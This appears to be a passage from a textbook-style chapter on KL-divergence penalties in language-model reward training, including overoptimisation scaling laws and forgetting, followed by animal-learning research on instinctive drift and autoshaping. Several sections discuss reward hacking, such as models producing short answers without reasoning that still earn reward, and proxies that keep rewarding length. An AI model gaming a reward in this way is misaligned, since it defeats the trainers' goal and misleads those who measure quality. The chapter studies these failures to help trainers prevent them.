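KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

with the sum running over every possible answer. The logarithm compares an answer's new probability with its old one, and the sum averages these comparisons over the answers that the trained model now gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of 0.

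Suppose training raises the citation model's probability of admitting from 0.01 to 0.5. The divergence is then

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342 ≈ 1.61

Raising the rate of admissions from 1 percent to 2 percent moves the system only 0.004 nats from its starting behaviour, while reaching the trainer's goal of 99 percent moves it 4.50 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's gives 0.64 for the even split. If the trained model always admitted, the divergence would be 4.6 averaged over the trained model's answers and infinite averaged over the starting model's, because the trained model would never give the answer that the starting model gives 99 times in 100. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, though Lambert notes that people in the field call it one.

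Penalties normally use the KL divergence of the current model from the starting model, which a trainer can estimate from answers the current model already writes during training. For each answer, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the current model assigns to the tokens, then subtracts the starting model's total for the same tokens. The average difference over many answers approximates the divergence. Longer answers tend to produce larger differences because they have more tokens on which the two models can differ.

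### Putting a price on distance

With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Moving the citation model from 1 percent honest to 99 percent raises its average reward by 0.98. At a β of 0.1 the move costs 0.45, so it pays. At 0.5 it costs 2.25, so it doesn't.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which Lambert derives roughly as follows:

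1. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of Σ π(a) [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − r(a)/β ].
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket equals log( π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)) ).
3. The quantities π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, which is a proper policy.
4. The expression to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies match. The minimum is therefore at π = π*.

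So the best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the citation model, with a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 otherwise, the share of honest answers is

0.01 × exp(1/β) / (0.01 × exp(1/β) + 0.99)

| β | Honest answers under the best policy | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
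| 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The results change abruptly because β appears inside an exponential. To reach the target of 99 percent honest answers, the trainer needs a β of about 0.109. If the model had started at 1 honest answer in 10,000, a β of 0.1 would give only 69 percent, and the trainer would need a β of about 0.072 to reach 99 percent.

Training settles there because the penalty makes both kinds of answer score the same, so neither has an advantage. At a β of 0.2, an admission has become 60 times as likely as it was, so its penalty is 0.2 × log 60 = 0.82, which reduces its reward of 1 to 0.18. An invention has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and raises its score from 0 to 0.18.

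A behaviour with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, since 0 × exp(r/β) is 0 for any reward and any β above 0. Language models don't assign exact zeros, but an honest answer with a starting probability of one in a billion would reach only about 0.002 percent at a β of 0.1. A penalised optimum also can't remove a behaviour completely. Some inventions remain at every β in the table, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any penalty above zero forces a trade-off between average penalised reward and the probability of bad outputs.

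Under the formula, answers with equal scores keep their starting proportions. Inventions that name a real journal start out five times as common as honest answers, and they stay so with the faulty grader that always passes them. Lowering β removes the other inventions but can't raise honest answers above 17 percent.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) argues that a KL penalty preserves the starting model's mixture of accepted answers, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one of its experiments, training without it was already suppressing reward hacking. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

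### True quality rises, then falls

Trainers adopted the penalty largely because of reward models. A reward model's scores become less reliable as the model being trained produces answers less like those the reward model learned from, which often came from the starting model. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they trained language models on the proxies' scores,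 using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the proxy to pick the best of n answers.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. The curves became simple when they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)
- Reward training: gain = d(a − b·log d)

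Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to the penalty β. For reward training, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain reaches its peak of 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to zero at 148 nats. Cutting b to 0.3 would move the peak to 106 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b and nearly the same a, so they allowed much more training before quality declined.

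Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reward training fits less well near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily account for the decline. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score comes from noise, but the true quality still rises. For the true quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow or become systematic as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers happen to be better, which keeps rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

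In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping an unpenalised run earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the proxy overstated quality by more. They warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

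Fresh comparisons looked more promising in theory. If a trainer divides the same distance d among k rounds, and before each round trains a new reward model on comparisons of the current answers, the formula predicts an additional gain of b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues hadn't tested this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

### What later experiments confirmed

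The rise and fall has held up well, even in training without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the language model directly on human comparisons. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward as r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to the same request cancels the Z terms and gives the formula DPO uses for training.

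*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third related method on summarising Reddit posts, using seven values of β and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The formula for reward training fitted the curves, though a plain quadratic in d did about as well. Runs with a small β often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so the drop isn't inevitable at the distances tested.

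The effect of adding preference comparisons is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no simple law describing the improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

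The evidence is mixed on how well a penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty worked "decently well". Periodically replacing the reference model with the current one sometimes worked better, and a penalty on large gradients worked best overall, although replacement worked slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

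Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, which contradicts what Gao and colleagues measured. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. A penalty can improve a run of 1,000 steps because the run ends nearer the peak. There is much less support for the claim that it improves the answers at the same divergence.

One reason for the weak results is that the penalty restricts the policy's movement equally in every direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this criticism and instead suppresses updates for which the reward model seems unreliable. On a 1-billion-parameter model, this method achieved a higher gold score than the penalty did at any value of β tested. A larger β kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced exploration.

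### Forgetting

The penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Training on a new task can worsen performance on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found surprisingly little of it in reward training, even without a KL penalty.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some models learned from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and others learned from examples of successful attempts. Both groups improved on the new task. The rewarded models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and coding for the language models and opening drawers for the robot. Scores on these tests fell much more for the models trained on examples, especially after training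 on maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to study what predicts forgetting, because they needed far more runs than large models allow. They first trained it to classify clothes and to label handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. KL divergence on the digits predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the same curve covered both kinds of training. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less closely, with an R² of 0.71.

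These figures use a divergence averaged over the starting model's answers, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers. In the small classifier, the usual version did almost as well, at 0.93. With either version, a trainer can measure the divergence on the new task without testing every old ability.

Reward training tends to keep a model close to its original behaviour because the model learns only from answers it already gives. Reward training also differs from ordinary training on examples by learning from failures, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately. A method that trained only on the model's own current successes behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' successes and failures caused about as much forgetting as ordinary training on examples.

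For an idealised learner with a reward of 0 or 1, reward training provably ends at the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always succeed. This is the starting policy with the failures removed and the probabilities of the successes scaled up in proportion. The best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy approaches the same result as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks to 0. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of the proof.

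The closest policy that always succeeds can still be far from the starting model. If the model initially succeeds with probability p, the distance is −log p. That is 4.6 nats for the citation model, and it would be 9.2 nats if honest answers had started at 1 in 10,000.

The training method seems to matter mainly because it affects how far the model ends up from where it started. In the small classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own outputs. Training on those labels as examples caused less forgetting than reward training did. They had no explanation for why a larger divergence on a new task would damage old abilities, and they hadn't tested the largest models.

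*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reward training causes less forgetting. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the puzzles from another model's answers, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4 points. After reward training, it rose by 0.5 points, and the model did much better on the puzzles.

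Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show that the relation can fail.

| Training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, from its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
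| General knowledge, from another model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Arithmetic puzzles, by reward | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

The last row shows more than ten times the divergence of the first, but almost no forgetting. Some of this may reflect a difference in scale between tasks, since divergences on the puzzles were far higher under every method. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. But the first two rows concern the same task, and there too the higher divergence came with less forgetting. KL divergence seems useful for comparing similar runs on one task, but a trainer can't predict the damage from it alone.

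Chen and colleagues also compared reward training at a β of 0.05 with training at 0. Forgetting was much the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Using fresh answers from the model itself made a bigger difference than changing β. Even training on examples caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, but a single set written before training did not have this effect.

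Reward training can still cause forgetting. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented a model's behaviour as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one that could move towards the new task. Reward training moved the second hump and barely changed the first, but it changed the first more as they moved the target further away. When the curve had only one hump, reward training caused slightly more forgetting than training on examples did.

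### Large harmless moves and small harmful ones

KL divergence measures changes in probability, regardless of how much they matter. Suppose the citation model used to begin 1 answer in 1,000 with "Good question" and now begins all of them that way. That change adds 6.9 nats, more than the 4.5 added by going from 1 percent honest to 99 percent. Going from dangerous medical advice in 1 answer in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds only 0.036 nats. At a β of 0.1, a gain of 0.004 in average reward would outweigh the penalty for that change.

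Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with very little divergence.

Averaging over requests can hide a large change. If requests for unverifiable sources make up 1 percent of the training mixture and behaviour on other requests stays the same, the move to 99 percent honesty raises the average divergence by only 0.045 nats. A harmful change of the same size on an equally rare kind of request would raise the average by the same amount, so the trainer should also measure the divergence separately for each kind of request.

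### Choosing β

According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still included a KL penalty in 2026. Recipes that use answer-checking programs are more likely to weaken or omit it. DAPO's original recipe has no KL penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0 for all their language models.

There are good reasons to drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A program that compares an answer with a key stays accurate when the model's writing changes, so the main argument for staying close is weaker. Learning to reason at length may also require a large move, which the penalty discourages. Forgetting has turned out to be milder than many people expected, and clipping already slows the drift. The penalty also requires the trainer to keep the starting model in memory and run it on every answer.

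Zero is still not a safe default for β, the weight on the KL penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which a smaller β led to shorter answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. Removing the penalty from DAPO with only two answers per group made training unstable. Larger groups also improved accuracy, so the missing penalty wasn't the only problem.

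A trainer who knows the starting rate and the target can start by using the formula for the best policy to calculate the largest β at which the target is still the optimum. For the citation model, this is 0.109. With a larger β, training can't reach the target however long it runs. The calculation assumes a reward between 0 and 1. If the trainer multiplies every score by 10, β has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

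GRPO rescales the scores but usually not the penalty, so the same β restrains the model less in a group with one success in 16 than in one split evenly between successes and failures. Published values of β therefore don't carry over from one method to another.

The safe distance also differs between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the usual KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictability that uses no reference model. With the bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences that models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse. In well-tuned runs with the KL penalty, divergence rose early and then grew slowly.

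Lambert notes that a sudden jump in divergence can mean a bug or a broken model. Divergence is more informative alongside other measurements. In a failing run described in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), reward rose at first while divergence climbed and the answers shrank towards the minimum length. A rule against very short answers stabilised the next version, whose divergence stayed close to zero. For the citation model, the trainer would also track answer length, scores on arithmetic and French, and the librarian's verdicts on sampled sources.

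It makes sense to try several values of β and save copies of the model throughout each run. The trainer can then plot the librarian's verdicts against divergence and keep the copy with the best verdicts, provided its other abilities are intact. That copy may come from well before the end of the run. If the runs all fall on the same curve, as they did for Gao and colleagues, changing β further will only move the stopping point. The trainer would then do better to improve the grader.

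## When innate responses override reward in animals

Animal trainers use no penalty to keep an animal close to its innate behaviour, but a trained animal sometimes drifts back towards it anyway, even when the trained response still earns food.

### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland ran a company in Arkansas that used operant conditioning to train animals for shop displays, fairs, zoos and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their first report, ten years earlier, had been wholly optimistic, but in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) they described what had gone wrong since.

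For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a coin. When they added the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins for each piece of food, and the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned nothing and delayed the food, but it kept getting worse, and they gave up on the display.

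Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins and a piggy bank. At first a pig would run to each coin, carry it to the bank and hurry back for the next. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that their pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them much hungrier only strengthened the habit.

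In another exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule onto a slide, then pecked it off the end to a customer. Most chickens learned this, but about 20 percent started dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. They almost never did this until the capsules began to roll. Other chickens pulled a loop to swing a toy bat, and got food if the ball hit the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball and pecked it. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so they could not have been rewarded with food for pecking it.

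The Brelands called this instinctive drift. If an animal has strong instinctive behaviours close to the trained response, its behaviour gradually shifts towards them, even when this delays or prevents the reward. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help them get the shell off a crayfish. Pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. All of this takes more effort than the trained response, so laziness is not the explanation. (Language models can also return to earlier behaviour, but they have no feeding instinct to return to.)

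The Brelands' cases have gaps as evidence. They picked them "more or less at random" from a great many failures and gave few counts, so we can't tell how often drift occurs. The raccoon case involves only one animal. Its behaviour got much worse when the Brelands doubled the number of coins, so the harder task may have been part of the trouble. They had no comparison animals that handled coins unconnected with food. Because they ran a business, they could replace an exhibit that failed and had little reason to find out which detail was responsible. However, they had years of practice and lost money when a display failed, so poor technique is unlikely to explain the failures of a whole series of pigs.

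### Autoshaping and negative automaintenance

*Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck* (Brown and Jenkins, 1968) provided better-controlled evidence. To test whether pigeons would learn to peck a key without the usual shaping, Brown and Jenkins briefly lit a key on the cage wall and then delivered grain, whatever the bird did. According to Lewon and Domjan, 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds that got the food before the light, or got food and light at unrelated times, did not reliably peck. Accidental reinforcement, Skinner's explanation for superstition in pigeons, can't account for a bird's first peck, because reinforcement can only strengthen a peck that has already happened.

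This became known as autoshaping. The birds lost no food by pecking, but in 1969 Williams and Williams ran a version in which they did. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, but if the bird pecked the key, they cancelled the grain on that trial. Psychologists call this procedure negative automaintenance. Lewon and Domjan report that all 10 birds trained this way from the start began to peck, and 9 kept pecking, even though no peck at the lit key had ever led to food on the same trial. Other birds, which had first earned food by pecking, slowed down only slightly under the new rule and went on pecking for over 1,000 trials.

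Other researchers have found less persistent pecking. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria and colleagues put 12 pigeons through 17 to 27 sessions of the procedure and reported that pecking fell to an average of 1.3 responses per minute. They estimated that it would settle close to the rate of an untrained bird. One difference between the procedures could matter. Sanabria and colleagues left the light on for a fixed time, whereas Williams and Williams turned it off as soon as a bird pecked, which may itself have been mildly rewarding.

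Two earlier experiments suggest that pigeons peck less when pecking cancels food but don't stop, a result between "unaffected" and "virtually eliminated". Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman (1974), in *Autoshaping*, gave the same pigeons three key colours. Pecking earned food with one colour and cancelled food with another, and the third colour never came with food. The birds generally pecked most at the colour that rewarded pecking and least at the colour without food, so the cancellation rule reduced pecking, but less than the absence of food did. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, where pecks cancelled food, with a white key, where food came equally often regardless of pecking. Their birds were sensitive to the difference but still pecked the red key.

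A count of key pecks can also overstate how much reward has changed a pigeon's behaviour. The pigeon may stop hitting the key but still walk up to the light and peck the wall beside it, without losing any food.

The form of an animal's response can suggest that it is innate. In the first autoshaping experiment with rats, which Lewon and Domjan describe, a lit lever slid into the cage for 15 seconds before each reward. Rats that were about to get food licked and gnawed the lever, while rats that were about to get pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain mostly sniffed and pawed it. These would be strange ways to try to operate a lever, which suggests that the rats were reacting to the coming reward rather than trying to earn it.

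Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested whether animals approach and peck a signal for food because they have learned from past meals that doing so gets food. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never approached or pecked food for themselves. They then paired a lit key with force-fed food, water or sand, and cancelled the delivery if the chick responded. The chicks still approached the key and directed feeding movements at it if it signalled food, or drinking movements if it signalled water. They did neither for sand.

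### Chicks that had to walk away from food

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. For 20 of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so walking towards the cup left the chick further from it. A chick that started one metre behind the cup and walked a metre towards it ended up two metres behind. If it walked a metre away, the cup followed for two metres and caught up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick had to walk two metres to reach a cup that started one metre away.

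The second group did well, so the cup's movement alone doesn't explain why the first group struggled to learn to walk away. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, cite the first group as a classic case of an innate tendency to approach food. However, these chicks had eaten from the cup before, so habit may have contributed. Woodruff and Starr's force-fed chicks are better evidence that approach needs no practice.

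### Pressing and holding back in people

People show a milder version of the same difficulty. *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which people respond to four pictures. They must press a button for two of the pictures, to win money with one and to avoid losing money with the other. For the other two they must not press, again either to win or to avoid losing.

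An ideal learner would find it equally easy to learn to press or to hold back, whether to win or to avoid a loss. People who had to learn by trial and error were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. Like the pigeons, some did substantially worse than chance when they had to hold back to win. After experimenters explained the rules and gave them plenty of practice, people got more than 95 percent right, though the prospect of a loss still slowed their presses.

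The strength of the bias may also change with age. Raab and Hartley (2020), in *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning*, had 61 people aged 8 to 25 play a version of the task with robots that gave or took tickets. Adolescents were less biased than children or adults. Each age group had only about 20 people and no one was followed over time, so the result needs repeating.

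### The two-controller account

A popular explanation is that two learning systems compete to control the same movement. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) built an early general model of this kind and applied it to the pigeons whose pecks cancelled their food. The instrumental controller learns what each action earns. The Pavlovian controller learns only how much reward to expect in a situation, whatever the animal does, and promotes action when that expectation is high. Guitart-Masip and colleagues write the combination as

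strength of acting = Q(act) + b + πV

strength of refraining = Q(refrain)

Here Q is the learned value of an action and b is a fixed bias towards acting. V is the expected reward in the situation, and π (a single number, not a policy) sets how strongly that expectation promotes action. Prediction errors update both Q and V, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

Suppose a pigeon has learned that refraining from pecking brings food worth 0.8 and that pecking brings nothing. If it went by learned value alone, it would never peck. But suppose b is 0.2 and π is 1. A bird that has been refraining expects 0.8, so the Pavlovian bonus is 0.8 and the strength of pecking is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. This is more than the 0.8 for refraining, so the bird pecks, even though both learned values are correct.

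Each peck then costs the bird its food, which lowers V and weakens the bonus. If V moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, and the bird always takes the stronger option, the first nine trials go like this:

| Trial | Expected reward V | Strength of pecking | Strength of refraining | What the bird does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Pecks, no food |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.80 | Pecks, no food |
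| 3 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pecks, no food |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Refrains, eats |
| 5 | 0.605 | 0.805 | 0.80 | Pecks, no food |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 | Refrains, eats |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Refrains, eats |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Refrains, eats |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Pecks, no food |

After three lost meals the bird refrains, but the food it then gets raises V and brings the pecking back. V settles around 0.6, where the two strengths are equal. Since V follows the average amount of food, the bird must be refraining on 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, of trials. It keeps losing a quarter of its food however long training continues. The models that researchers fit to people are less abrupt because they turn strengths into probabilities. If such a model made no allowance for lapses of attention, a lead of 0.2 for pressing would give a 55 percent chance of pressing.

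Punishment works differently in this model. Suppose acting avoids a loss of 0.8. An animal that expects the loss has a V of −0.8, which cuts the strength of acting from 0.2 to −0.6. Refraining is worth −0.8, so acting still wins, but narrowly. Once the animal avoids the loss reliably, V rises towards 0 and the interference disappears, whereas in the food case success strengthens the temptation to make the mistake. The prediction fits a finding Lewon and Domjan mention from research on animal avoidance, that fear fades over long training while the avoidance continues.

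The pecks themselves also provide some evidence for two controllers. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, timed how long each peck lasted. Short pecks occurred equally often whether or not they were rewarded, but long pecks did respond to reward. They proposed that short pecks come from the bird's normal feeding pattern and that food directly increases them.

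The formula probably separates learned values from the bonus too cleanly. Dorfman and Gershman discuss work by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster when rewarded for pressing than when rewarded for holding back. If so, part of the bias is in the learned values rather than the bonus.

### Why some animals stop

In the worked example, π has to exceed 0.75 for the bird to start pecking. If π were 0.5, the strength of pecking would never rise above 0.6, and the bird would collect all its food. A modest difference in π can therefore determine whether a bird pecks persistently or hardly at all.

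*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) used a difference of this sort to explain why Sanabria's pigeons stopped pecking and most of Williams and Williams's didn't. In its model, one system plans ahead and predicts that pecking will lose the food. A second system attaches value to objects, such as the key light or the food hopper, and favours actions directed at valuable ones. Each bird has a weight that sets how much the second system influences its behaviour.

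The idea came from rats. When a lever signals food, some rats (sign-trackers) go to the lever, and others (goal-trackers) go to where the food will arrive. The simulated pigeons with a high weight behaved like sign-trackers and lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in a session. Those with a low weight pecked a little at first and then stopped, like Sanabria's birds. One of Williams and Williams's pigeons had done the same and collected over 90 percent of its food.

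The explanation is plausible, but the simulations support it only weakly. Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model by hand to reproduce the general shape of the results. They also used the same simulated procedure for both experiments, although the real ones treated the light differently. Neither group of pigeons had been sorted into sign-trackers and goal-trackers. A direct test would be to classify birds during ordinary autoshaping, then introduce the cancellation rule and see which ones keep pecking.

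### Responses and cues that reward affects unequally

In drift and autoshaping, animals do too much of something, but reward can also fail to increase a behaviour that the animal performs readily. In 1975 Shettleworth gave hungry golden hamsters food for performing one of several natural activities. Digging, scrabbling at the walls and rearing up increased a great deal, while face-washing, scratching and scent-marking increased much less. Hamsters that expect food tend to dig and scrabble more and wash less, so rewarding washing with food creates an expectation that suppresses it. A similar effect may explain why the licking of Thorndike's cats shrank to a flick of the tongue when licking opened the door.

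Bolles made the corresponding argument about punishment in 1970. A frightened rat mostly freezes, flees or fights. It can learn within a few trials to run from a dangerous compartment to a safe one, but it may need hundreds of trials to learn to press a lever that prevents a shock, and some never learn. Bolles concluded that animals learn an avoidance response quickly only if it is one of their natural defences. Even running is difficult to learn if the animal freezes instead. Raab and Hartley cite experiments in which rodents had trouble learning to cross a chamber because they froze at the warning signal.

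The formula's single bonus for acting is too crude for this, because fleeing and pressing a lever are both actions. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, separated action from direction. Their 46 volunteers learned which mushrooms to collect and which to reject. In one block, acting meant moving the cursor onto a mushroom to collect it, and in the other it meant rejecting one by moving the cursor away or letting go of the mouse button. Background images that the volunteers had learned to associate with winning money made them more likely to collect and less likely to reject. Images associated with losing did the opposite. Learning about the mushrooms didn't differ between the two blocks, so the difference in the images' effects seems to have come from Pavlovian responses.

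Animals also learn about some cues more readily than others. In 1966 Garcia and Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while each lick also set off a light and a click. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and click, and the shocked rats avoided the light and click but not the taste. If the taste had simply been more noticeable, both groups should have avoided it more than the light and click. The learning rate must therefore depend on the particular combination of cue and outcome, not just on how noticeable each one is.

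The type of cue also affects how an animal responds. Lewon and Domjan describe rats that approached a light paired with food but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicker. A trainer who wants a rat to wait at the food cup would do better with the clicker, even if the rat learns equally well that each signal means food.

### What trainers can do about it

One remedy is to provide a harmless target for the innate response. Lesaint and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a second key lit up at the same time as the first, but pecking the second key had no effect. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to the second key and lost less food. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched to the newly harmless key.

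A harmless key that stayed lit all the time attracted pecks when it was the only key, but not when either of the other keys was available. Lesaint and colleagues attribute this to the long periods when the constant light came with no food. A trainer who uses this remedy should therefore turn the harmless target on just before the reward. The remedy works only if the behaviour can be redirected, and it wouldn't help with a pig trained to carry coins, because a pig rooting at a decoy isn't carrying them.

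A second option is to change the task to suit the animal. The Brelands wanted a chicken just to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half the birds scratched at the floor while they waited. The Brelands added a tune and presented the bird as a dancing chicken. Each performer might make over 10,000 scratches in a three-hour day, none of them needed to get food. For the birds trained to play baseball, the Brelands put the cage back to keep the ball out of reach.

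Zoos have used autoshaping deliberately. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes a project that used it to get penguins to spend more time at a feeding device in their pool, and so more time swimming. These successes are good evidence that an innate response can be useful, but they also show that the trainer gets a reliable behaviour by giving up some control over which behaviour it is.

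Giving the animal more control over its rewards might also help. Dorfman and Gershman suggest that the brain relies on the Pavlovian controller when actions seem to make little difference. They tested this with an online button-pressing game for small amounts of real money. One coloured square usually paid if people pressed, and another usually paid if they didn't. The researchers varied people's control with a third square, for which pressing paid half the time in the low-control version and 80 percent of the time in the high-control version.

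People were more biased towards pressing when they had less control. The difference was small in both experiments, though, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. The analysis included 185 of the 271 people recruited for one experiment and 129 of 183 for the other, because the rest made too many errors. An animal trainer could give an animal more control by making food depend on the trained response as consistently as possible and avoiding giving food without that response. This takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it would have corrected the behaviour of the Brelands' pigs.

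Practice reduced the bias in both of Dorfman and Gershman's experiments. Their theory predicts that the bias will eventually vanish, since an animal with enough experience can rely on what it has learned about its own actions. Pigeons that kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials and pigs that got worse over months are hard to reconcile with this prediction. Dorfman and Gershman list negative automaintenance among the things their theory doesn't yet explain.

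### Whether these cases refute conditioning theory

Breland and Breland called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed three assumptions: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well.

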